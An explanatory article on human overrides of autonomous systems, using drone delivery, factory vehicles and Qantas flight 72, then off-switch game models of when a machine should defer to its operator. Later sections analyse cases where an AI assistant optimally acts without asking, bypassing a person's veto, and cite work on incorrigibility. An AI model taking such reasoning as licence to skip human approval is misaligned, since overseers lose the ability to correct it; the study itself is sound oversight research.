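# Operator override of autonomous systems: stopping, destroying, recalling and redirecting machines that lack information

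## What is an operator override?

An operator override is a command a person gives to change what an autonomous machine would otherwise do. Engineers build overrides into rockets, drones, driverless cars, aircraft, weapons and software agents. An override may last a few seconds or destroy the machine. Engineers usually include them because a person may learn something the machine cannot detect.

Delivery drones run by Wing, a US company, fly a planned route to the customer's address, hover about 25 feet up, lower the package on a tether and fly back to a charging pad, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Suppose a drone is a minute away when the customer phones to say that children have run into the part of the garden where the package is due to land. The drone's flight plan still lists the garden as clear. The person at the company who handles the problem is the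 operator, meaning the person responsible for a system while it runs, whether on board or at a distance. If the operator orders the drone to hold off or bring the package back, and the drone does so instead of making the delivery, the order is an override.

Blanks, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, describes operators who oversee many flights at once from an office, with no joystick and no live camera picture. They watch the progress of the flights, the weather, other air traffic and the health of the system. The telephone call is essential to the story because such an operator cannot see the children either and has to hear about them from somebody else.

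The drone is autonomous in roughly the sense used in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), meaning that it can perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct guidance from outside, particularly from human operators. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) splits this ability into five functions. Perception turns sensor input into usable information, reflection keeps a model of the surroundings up to date, goal management picks the goals that matter at the moment, planning works out the actions, and self-adaptation adjusts the goals and the planning over time. A system behaves autonomously, on this definition, if it performs all five with little or no intervention from people or other systems. A drone that follows a computed route may fall short on self-adaptation. "Little or no" leaves room for overrides, and a definition that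 allowed no intervention would exclude most of the machines that people now call autonomous.

### The five commands

Harel and colleagues give three more cases, all involving a vehicle that carries packages around a factory. A worker drops a contact lens, which the vehicle cannot see, and needs the vehicle to stop at once. Workers load the wrong package and want the vehicle back. Emergency work blocks the normal route, so somebody has to tell the vehicle to use the ramp behind a certain building. Harel and colleagues present these as problems that designers have yet to solve. The cases correspond to three of the five basic override commands: stop, return home and redirect. The other two are to destroy the machine and take over its controls.

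| Command | What it preserves | What it gives up | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine, its load and usually the chance to carry on | Time, and the ability to move out of the way of something else | Yes, if the machine can wait safely where it is |
| Destroy | People and property in the machine's path | The machine, its load and the task | No |
| Return home | The machine and its load | The task for now, and the energy for the trip | Yes, while enough energy remains to turn round |
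| Redirect | The task in altered form, with the machine still steering itself | The original route, target or timing | Usually, until the machine has acted on the new instruction |
| Take over | The task, and the freedom to improvise | The machine's own control, with any protections that come with it | Yes, by handing control back, though the effects of the person's handling remain |

The effect of stopping depends heavily on the machine. A ground vehicle comes to rest, but a drone hovering in mid-air keeps draining its battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. Even in factories, safety standards sort stops into categories according to when, if ever, the power goes off.

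An operator who redirects a drone gives it a new destination or constraint and leaves it to work out the movements, whereas an operator who takes over controls the movements directly. Some systems allow redirection without takeover, as Wing's does for an operator with no joystick. A proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would make this arrangement common by having staff called flight coordinators send high-level commands through automated systems. In a summary of responses to the proposal, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted complaints from industry groups that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review in early December.

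### Overrides, deference and triggers

An override takes effect regardless of the result of the machine's own calculation, whereas a system that defers chooses to wait for a person's decision or to accept it. Suppose the drone's software combined the operator's message about the children with its own sensor readings and could have decided either way. If the drone then held off, it deferred to the operator, whose message was in effect advice.

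An operator override takes effect regardless of what the machine's software calculates. A command that the software treats as just one input to its calculation looks the same from outside as long as the result matches what the operator wants. But if the software rates a delivery as safe and the operator says no, the machine may still go ahead. An engineer who wants a true override therefore has to keep the command out of the calculation, for instance with a separate circuit that cuts the motors or a command that the planning software cannot reject.

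A person can set off some of these functions (a commanded trigger), or the system can set them off under built-in rules, with no person acting at that moment (an automatic trigger). Auto-home, the built-in function that returns a machine to a set place, can have either kind of trigger. An operator can send the drone home after the customer's call, and Wing also programs its drones to abort a delivery and return, or to make a slow controlled landing, when they cannot complete a mission as planned. Auto-destruct, a built-in function that destroys or disables the machine, can also have either kind. A safety officer can destroy a stray rocket by radio, or an onboard computer can destroy it when it crosses a preset limit. The space industry calls both flight termination. The "auto" in these names refers to the built-in routine, whether a person or the system sets it off.

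In practice, the two triggers differ in what information can set them off. An automatic trigger needs no radio link or operator on duty, but it responds only to conditions that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect, which may not include children in a garden. A commanded trigger can be used in response to any information that reaches a person, but only if an operator is on duty and the radio link works.

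Writers on human control also classify systems by the person's role in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can step in. Overrides apply mainly to on-the-loop systems, which are close to what *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) describes as delegated autonomy, in which drones follow planned paths, avoid obstacles and adapt to the weather while operators keep the authority to intervene. Usage varies, however. According to Commercial UAV News' *How the Drone Industry Is Responding to the BVLOS NPRM*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, uses "pilot in the loop" for the general idea that a human stands behind every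 flight, which would also cover Wing's office-based operators.

### The chain behind every override

To protect the children in the garden, an operator needs more than the authority to override the drone. The operator has to notice the problem, understand what it means for this flight and decide to act. The command then has to reach the drone, the drone has to carry it out, and the resulting state has to be safe.

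The chance that all six links hold is the product of the chances for each one, given that the earlier ones held. If each chance were 95%, for illustration, the override would work about 74% of the time, since 0.95 to the sixth power is 0.735. If one link never holds, the override never works, and improving the other five does not help. For example, a faster radio makes no difference if the operator has not heard about the children.

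The links also have to be completed in the time available. In its *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), the FAA expects a drone delivery to take 30 to 90 seconds, from the customer's approval to the drone's return to cruising flight. If the children run out just as that period begins, the customer's call takes 20 seconds to get through, and the operator needs 10 more to find the right flight, the quickest deliveries will be over by the time the operator can send a command.

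Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, psychology and law to reach a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They set four conditions for a person overseeing an AI system to be able to reduce risk. The person needs causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of the remedy), self-control (the ability to choose an action and follow it through) and intentions that fit the job. In the drone case, noticing and understanding come under epistemic access, deciding under self-control and intentions, and the arrival and execution of the command under causal power.

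Sterz and colleagues call an option a "pseudo-option" when a person seems able to influence the system but lacks the causal power to do so. Examples include a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a production line for no reason. Lack of time can have the same effect as a broken button, because a person may be unable to use an option that lasts a split second.

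Their conditions come from argument, not experiment, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. On their account, a person without causal power or sufficient knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome. If an override exists only on paper, the operator can still be blamed for harm that nobody in that position could have prevented.

Designers most easily take the first link, noticing, for granted. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly warned safety engineers against answering every hazard by saying that the operator will prevent it. They argued that a person standing by to intervene is a safety function, and that engineers have to show it will work reliably. One reason for doubt was the "control-room problem" of nuclear and chemical plants, where operators struggle to stay alert through quiet periods and then must suddenly act without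 the understanding or practice they need. Alexander and colleagues thought that supervisors of highly autonomous drones would be much more like these operators than like pilots or air traffic controllers, whose work keeps them busy. The job that Blanks describes, in which operators monitor the whole system and respond only as needed, looks a lot like the supervision they had in mind.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention. An emergency stop requires a restart procedure, which may be awkward, so even an alert operator may decide not to use it. An intervention is temporary. The system stays active in the background and resumes its work immediately when the intervention ends, either on the person's command or automatically after a set time or event. For example, a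 driver might pause automatic parking until a group of preschoolers has passed, or briefly steer by hand to keep the car off the ground around a tree. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes.

Herrmann's main example is the automatic braking system in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the system may brake against the driver's wishes, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the system for a preset time and signal when it comes back on. Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because the interruption is costly and the restart slow, and instead let a doubtful process run on or find unofficial ways around it.

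He offers no measurements of this and notes that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface for researchers to test, but the reasoning is sound within those limits. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a stop would avert and C the loss that stopping would cause. Stopping is worthwhile when pH is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. If the loss is a tenth as large as the harm, the operator should wait until the danger is more than 10% likely. If it is a thousandth as large, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Some reluctance to press the button is therefore reasonable, and reducing the loss from a stop would justify using it earlier.

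Quick resumption has a drawback when the operator has acted on information that the system lacks. A timer can run out while the children are still in the garden, and the drone cannot tell that they are there. It is then better for the operator to end the pause by hand, which Herrmann's scheme also allows. Robot standards are stricter still about restarts after a failure. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA, FAA and ISO standards, into 21 subcategories. The rationale for the subcategory on starting and restarting is that the human operator must authorise a restart after an emergency stop. An example from an ISO standard allows autonomous operation to resume after a detected failure only through a deliberate restart from outside the workspace that people and robots share. A robot that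 has just malfunctioned probably needs such a strict procedure, but a short pause for passing children does not.

Eleven of the 361 requirements concern override and shut-down. Here Mavridou and colleagues require that the override itself happen safely, without inadvertent harm to the crew or the vehicle. If the operator's command cut the motors of the drone hovering 25 feet above the garden, the drone would obey and fall on the children. Wing's contingency landing is safer because the drone descends slowly and aims for trees or fields, where people and traffic are less likely.

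The count of requirements shows what standards bodies and researchers ask for, but it is little evidence of how well machines comply. Another 18 requirements deal with safe mode, in which a robot that passes a safety threshold takes protective action or prompts the operator to take control. Mavridou and colleagues treat the human override as the final layer of control, for use when these automatic safeguards fail. Part of the machine may therefore already be broken when the operator uses the override, so the command has to produce a safe state without relying on that part.

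## What can an operator know that the system does not?

An operator usually overrides a machine because the operator knows something relevant to the decision that the machine does not. This private information comes in at least five kinds: facts outside the sensors' reach, false sensor data that the software accepts, a change of orders or plans since the machine set off, wishes that nobody wrote into its goal, and evidence that the machine itself is faulty. It helps to distinguish them because they have different remedies. For example, a better camera may reveal an unseen obstacle but not a cancelled order.

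### Five kinds of missing information

In the factory case from Harel and colleagues, the vehicle's sensors cannot detect the dropped contact lens even when they are all working. The worker knows about it because it fell out of her eye. Harel and colleagues raise a similar worry about a valet-parking robot, which might not discover a child forgotten in a car or a pet asleep underneath one.

False data is harder for software to handle than missing data. Engineers can program a machine to slow down or ask for help when a reading is absent, but a false reading looks like any other unless the software checks it against a second source. Harel and colleagues imagine testing the vehicle with two posts set slightly further apart than its width. The vehicle may pass between them because it has misclassified one or both posts, and an onlooker would see only a successful manoeuvre.

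Orders and plans can change after a machine departs, as with the wrong package and the blocked route in the same factory. Driverless cars face the same problem on public roads when police give instructions or diversions are badly marked, both of which Harel and colleagues list among the hard cases for these cars.

People find it difficult to write down everything they want from a machine. An employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot could specify how to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove or how the floor should look afterwards, and would still need rules about unplugging devices and the risk of breaking something. A delivery vehicle may splash people when crossing a puddle, or repeat its path so precisely that it wears away the grass. Harel and colleagues add that users may be unable to state some needs until they see a working machine that fails to meet them. In such a case, the operator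 learns what she wants by watching the machine do something else, so she could not have given it that information beforehand.

Finally, a person may have evidence of a fault that the machine's self-tests miss. Designers write those tests for the failures they can foresee, and the tests may run on the same hardware that has failed. On Qantas flight 72, for example, the tests ran on a faulty unit that was also feeding false data to the flight computers.

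### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the two events injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of those people were seriously injured.

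The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, so the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Three separate units also send the computers data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose when they detect a dangerous value. The true angle that day was about 2.3°, but unit 1 began to send brief spikes as high as 50.6°, labelled as valid. The other two units kept sending correct values.

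The computers therefore had enough information to ignore the spikes, and their software nearly always would have. It normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the median of the three units' values, the software held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit stayed wrong for more than a second, the software rejected it for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the software accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without repeating the comparison that had triggered the hold. A single short spike therefore did no harm, but a second one got through if it was present 1.2 seconds after the first began.

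The average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°, which in cruise would mean a severe stall. The computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, 10° in the nose-down direction. The stall protection contributed 4° of this, and a correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed 6°. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulator by assuming such a pair of spikes.

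The pilots had two minutes' warning that something was wrong. The autopilot disconnected, the captain began to fly by hand, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded on and off. Speed and altitude were fluctuating on the captain's display but steady on two independent sources, the first officer's display and the standby instruments, so he flew by those. He could not see the angle of attack, because the A330, like most aircraft, does not display it to the crew. A message reported a fault in the part of unit 1 that tracks the aircraft's motion, but none reported a fault in the part that was sending the spikes. Before the first pitch-down, no message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

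When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second. According to the ATSB, pilot inputs could have had no effect for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and 2.8 seconds in the second. Although he was flying by hand, the sidestick was still one of the inputs to the aircraft's computers, and their protective functions overrode it for those seconds.

The crew had an effective override, a button on the overhead panel that switched off the air-data part of unit 1. The ATSB concluded that pressing it was the only way they could have prevented the first pitch-down, but that nobody could reasonably have expected them to, since no message or procedure called for it. In 2006 another crew, on the same aircraft with the same faulty unit, had pressed the button after 30 minutes, when they noticed an intermittent fault light. After flight 72 Airbus issued a procedure,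 and a crew that met the same fault in December 2008 switched off the air data in 28 seconds. Airbus also rewrote the software, and the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that the new version dropped the 1.2-second hold.

This was the only such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, so it doesn't show how often pilots have information their aircraft lacks. But it is good evidence that an operator can know that something is wrong without knowing which control to use. The December crew had a written procedure, created because of the earlier accident, but no better view of the data.

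Sometimes the people on board know even less. Seven weeks after flight 72, an Airbus A320 stalled during low-speed checks near Perpignan, France, and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article on the French investigation, ice had blocked the plane's angle-of-attack sensors and the crew did not know.

### Why not just tell the system?

An override discards the machine's calculation, including the parts that were right. It seems better to give the machine the missing fact and let it decide again using all its information.

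*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) makes a mathematical case for this by modelling a person and an AI assistant who want the same outcome but observe different things. The assistant can act, wait for the person's decision or shut itself off. In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code scores 3 points on a version 1.0 computer and 5 on a version 2.0 computer. Running the wrong code loses 5 points on version 1.0 and 1 point on version 2.0, and doing nothing scores zero.

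If the assistant always waits and the person decides from her own knowledge alone, the best average is 1 point. The best average without messages is 1.75. If she tells the assistant the version number, it can run the code only when the two match, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the person can report everything she observes, some optimal strategy never requires the assistant to wait for her decision.

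Telling the machine a fact works well when the fact is simple and the machine can represent it. An instruction to use a certain ramp is enough for a factory vehicle whose map includes that ramp. The button on the A330's overhead panel worked in a similar way. It removed one bad source and let the flight computers continue with the other two, so the December crew did not have to take over from them.

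Language-model agents accept almost anything a user types, but they may not change their plans to match. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models by adding to, revising or retracting their instructions partway through tasks on websites. The updates generally improved the agents' success, but unevenly, and even capable agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done on the site with what the user now wanted.

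The proof by Garber and colleagues depends on conditions that real emergencies often do not meet. The conditions are that sending a message has no downside, messages arrive before anyone acts, there are at least as many possible messages as things the person might observe, and the assistant reasons correctly towards the shared goal.

An operator may not have time to explain what they know. If the factory vehicle moves at 1.5 metres per second and the worker needs four seconds to explain that there is a contact lens on the floor and where it is, the vehicle travels six metres during the explanation. Shouting "stop" takes perhaps half a second, in which the vehicle travels 75 centimetres. On flight 72, the first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, so no explanation could have helped once it began.

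The machine also often has no input format for what the operator knows. Harel and colleagues note that engineers can conceive of many conditions that current languages cannot describe, and that even when a condition can be described, it may be unclear how the system should respond. A delivery vehicle may have a field for blocked routes but none for contact lenses or wet pedestrians. A stop command avoids this problem because the person does the reasoning and sends only the conclusion.

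Even a fact in the right format may not change the decision. Suppose the vehicle's cameras show a clear path, so its software puts the chance of something fragile on the floor at one in 1,000. Suppose it also treats a worker's warning as ten times more likely if the hazard is real than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises the chance to only about 1%. If the software stops the vehicle only when the chance reaches 10%, the vehicle keeps going. The error is in the starting figure, because a clear picture is hardly any evidence about an object the cameras cannot see. To use the warning properly, the software would need an accurate model of its own blind spots.

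This is more serious when the machine may be broken, because an operator who reports a fault to a faulty system relies on some part of it to process the report correctly. On flight 72, the self-tests of unit 1 checked whether values fell within a permitted range, but the fault arose at a later stage, when the unit probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. The same check at that stage would not have helped much, because the false angles were within the permitted range.

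*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the same point about AI systems that learn what people value. Such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown command if the command carries information about which actions are good. Carey constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the system's model of human values remove that reason. Carey suggests looking for systems whose obedience requires less of the design to be correct, for instance one small, verified module instead of the whole model. This is another reason to make a stop command work independently of the machine's own calculations, although Carey also finds problems with simple ways of doing so.

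Distrusting a system can also create problems, because an operator who suspects a fault may not be able to tell which parts still work. The pilots of flight 72 left the second autopilot off for the rest of the flight, although the fault in unit 1 would not have affected it. The ATSB considered this understandable, but leaving the autopilot off added to the captain's workload.

So the objection holds when the operator has time to explain, the machine can represent the fact and its reasoning is sound. Otherwise, an override is the better choice. If the machine can wait safely, the operator can do both by stopping it first and explaining afterwards.

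### What the system knows and the operator does not

A system can also have information that its operator lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its cameras and force sensors detect that the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed. The floor operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. On Tong's invented scale, a fast retrieval gains 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is not. The operator calculates 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and lets the robot go ahead, although the robot's data point to a loss of 840.

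The robot could not have worked out those values by itself. It can estimate that a fast retrieval from a sound shelf leaves the item slightly out of line 15% of the time, but it cannot determine whether this operator accepts that risk in return for speed. In Tong's model, the right decision depends on both the robot's probabilities for the outcomes and the operator's values for them.

An operator with access to the machine's data may still miss important information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an AI agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. Showing every step creates a different problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents often produce information faster than users can follow it. On flight 72, warning messages scrolled past so quickly and repeated so often that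 the pilots could not tell which ones mattered.

Garber and colleagues give a precise test for whether one party's information contains the other's. A party's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the other party has already observed. If so, the better-informed party can decide alone, even if neither sees the whole situation. In the file-deletion example, neither party's observations are redundant, because knowing the version number leaves the two types of code equally likely, and knowing the type of code gives no information about the version.

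Most real cases probably fail the test too, because the operator and the machine get their information from different sources. The machine takes frequent measurements from where it is, while the operator hears from customers and colleagues, remembers earlier faults and knows what the task is for. Better sensors improve the machine's measurements but don't give it the operator's knowledge. A factory vehicle that could detect every contact lens on the floor would still need somebody to tell it that it was carrying the wrong package.

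## When should a system defer to its operator?

When a machine and its operator each know something the other does not, the machine sometimes does better to wait for the operator's decision and sometimes to act on its own data. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents this choice as a small mathematical model of a robot, a person and a switch. Most later work on the question starts from this model.

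### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which has a value U to the person. U is positive if the action would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot has only a probability distribution for U, and its designers built it to pursue whatever is best for her. It moves first and has three options.

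| Option | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot carries out the action and bypasses the off switch | U |
| Wait | The robot proposes the action, and the person allows it or switches the robot off | U if she allows it, 0 if she does not |
| Switch off | The robot shuts itself down | 0 |

A robot that does not wait should act if the average value of U, written E[U], is positive and switch off if it is negative. This gives max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and zero. If the robot waits, and the person is rational and perfectly informed, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) in each case and E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or zero, its average is never less than E[U] or zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of acting and switching off.

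Let G be the chance that the action is good times the average gain if it is, and let L be the chance that it is bad times the average loss if it is. Acting is worth G − L and switching off is worth zero. Waiting is worth G, because the person prevents all the losses. So waiting beats acting by L and switching off by G. It ties with one of them only if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is 99% sure of approval still gains slightly by waiting.

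Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The person's choice carries information because it depends on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, as by lightning, it would stop good and bad actions equally often, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

### An operator who makes mistakes

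Suppose a delivery drone's camera shows a dark patch on the lawn where the package is due to land. In this invented example, the patch is shade with probability 0.7, and the delivery is then worth +10. With probability 0.3 it is a pond, and the delivery is worth −20. The expected gain G is 7 and the expected loss L is 6, so going ahead is worth 1 point on average. Waiting for an operator who has the customer on the phone and never makes a mistake is worth 7.

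If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the patch is shade or a pond, they allow a good delivery with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. The drone's own information is so poor that acting on it is worth only 1 of the 7 points available, so waiting is better as long as e is below 6/13, about 46%. Even an operator only slightly better than a coin toss is worth asking.

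Waiting also drains the drone's battery and delays its next delivery. If this subtracts c points whatever the operator decides, waiting is worth 7 − 13e − c and is better than acting when e is below (6 − c)/13.

| Operator's error rate | Value of waiting, no delay cost | Value of waiting, delay costs 2 | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
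| 40% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

If waiting for the operator loses 2 points, the highest acceptable error rate falls from 46% to about 31%. If it loses 6 or more, waiting is not worthwhile even for a perfect operator. Deferring to an operator who errs 10% of the time gains 4.7 points over acting immediately, so if hovering loses 0.2 points a second, the drone can wait about 23 seconds for an answer before the delay cancels the gain.

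*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the value of waiting, whatever the system believes about U and whatever pattern human errors follow. It allows different error rates for good and bad actions, which matters if operators are, for example, quick to stop things and slow to approve them. With a single error rate e and no penalty for delay, waiting is better than acting when e is below L/(G + L). The drone's threshold is high because its possible losses are nearly as large as its possible gains. As the drone becomes surer that the patch is shade, L shrinks and the threshold falls, so waiting is better only if the operator makes fewer errors.

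### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

A single error rate implies that people err as often on obvious decisions as on difficult ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that people make most of their mistakes when little depends on the answer. In their formula, the person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where exp is the exponential function and β measures her irrationality in the same units as U. She correctly allows the action 73% of the time if U equals β, and 95% of the time if U is three times β. When β is close to zero she is almost always right, and when it is very large she is right about half the time.

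*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact rule for such a person and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot waits when μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), inclusive. Otherwise, without asking, it acts if μ is above that range and switches itself off if μ is below it.

| Standard deviation σ | Irrationality β | Largest mean at which the robot waits | Robot's confidence, at that mean, that the action is good |
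|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 98% |

Doubling the person's irrationality halves the range in which the robot waits, and doubling the robot's standard deviation quadruples it.

The rule follows from comparing pairs of possible outcomes, U = +x and U = −x. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act. By waiting, it loses x if the person wrongly stops the good action and saves x if she rightly stops the bad one. She is exp(x/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one, according to the formula for her behaviour. The bell curve makes U = +x exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely as U = −x. The expected savings exceed the expected losses if the first ratio is larger than the second, which means x/β > 2μx/σ². The x cancels, leaving μ < σ²/(2β). This condition is the same for every pair, so it holds for the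 whole curve.

Wängberg and colleagues object that bell-curve beliefs and this kind of human error are often not natural assumptions. The assumption about error is more worrying when applied to operators, because it implies that a person almost never approves a disaster. If U is −20 times β, she allows the action about twice in a billion tries. That may be reasonable for someone who knows what the action will do, but an operator who has not heard about the pond will approve the delivery however bad the result.

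In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Programming it to be less certain than that made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, by contrast, is hard to correct.

Waiting is not always the responsible choice. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear (σ is small) and the toddler would struggle to recognise a fault in its driving (β is large), so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

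### When the operator is missing information too

In all these versions the person knows U, even if she sometimes acts against it. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their file-deletion example, the File Deletion Game, the person knows only her computer's version and the assistant knows only which version its code suits. Running the code has these values in the four equally likely cases:

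| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose first that the assistant always waits. The person must then decide knowing only her row. On a version 1.0 computer, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On a version 2.0 computer, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2 on average, so she allows it. The top two cells yield 0 and the bottom two yield −1 and +5, for an average of 4/4 = 1 point.

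Without messages, the best policy is for the assistant to run version 1.0 code immediately and wait only when it has version 2.0 code. The person's rule stays the same. In the top left cell, the assistant now runs matching code that she would have stopped, which gains 3 points. In the top right cell, it waits and she prevents the crash, which scores 0. In the bottom left cell, the wrong code runs and loses 1 point, as it did before. In the bottom right cell, the assistant waits, she approves, and they gain 5 points. The average is (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

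So the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person in half of all cases, although they have exactly the same goal. Refusing to run any version 1.0 code would lower the average to 5/4. Never asking would lower it to 1/2, because version 2.0 code is as likely to lose 5 points as to gain them.

Under the best policy, the assistant asks only when it has version 2.0 code, so the person can also infer the type of code from being asked, which she could not do if the assistant asked every time. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication.

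The original off-switch game has a different result because the person has all the relevant information that the robot has. Under Garber and colleagues' test, this makes the robot's observations redundant, so it can always wait without loss. If the person's observations were redundant instead, the robot would never need to wait.

Informing the person better does not always make the assistant wait more, as a second version of the game shows. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the assistant has code of type A or type B.

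| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by waiting every time. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on the other two, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1 point. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. When it waits, she knows the code is type B, so she stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two. Type A contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and type B contributes 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so the average is 8/6 = 4/3 points.

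The extra digit is useful to her only if she also knows the type of code. Someone who can't tell 1.0 from 1.1 would stop type B code on both, so learning the type from the assistant's question would help her little. If she sees the full number, she can let type B code run on version 1.1. But the assistant can signal the type only by not asking about type A. If it asked every time, the average would be 7/6, which is better than 1 but worse than 4/3.

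Garber and colleagues found similar reversals in which giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the person a limited message, can make it wait less often. They leave open whether such cases are common outside constructed examples. In the example above, waiting less does no harm within the model, since the shared score rises from 1 to 4/3. But the score may leave out some of what the person cares about, and an assistant that avoids her veto to raise it may then be acting against her wishes.

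The best policies above require the person to draw the right inference from being asked. Garber and colleagues also studied a person who ignores what the question implies and decides only from her own observations. With such a person, better information can lower the score. An operator who has many flights to watch may well behave this way, so a company that adds a new display for its operators should check how the operators and the machine perform together, including how the machine's behaviour changes in response.

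### Wrong answers and wrong beliefs

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an AI agent built to serve human preferences may not wait for a person's decision, because it may not learn what the person prefers. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +90, so Rob is 90% sure that she wants it. On average, booking outright is worth 40, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable.

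Now suppose her answer has a small chance of being misleading. Rob might mishear her over a noisy line, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Here G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a misleading answer is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For the drone above the dark patch, the limit was 46%. Rob's limit is much lower because a bad booking is unlikely and would lose only 5 points on average, while a good one would gain 45 on average. The drone has a 30% risk of losing 20 points for the chance of gaining 10.

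Neth uses the example to separate deferring from learning. A system that learns Alice's answer can still choose what to do, whereas a system that defers has to do what she said. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Learning is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered. Learning her answer therefore does no harm here, but it doesn't protect Alice either.

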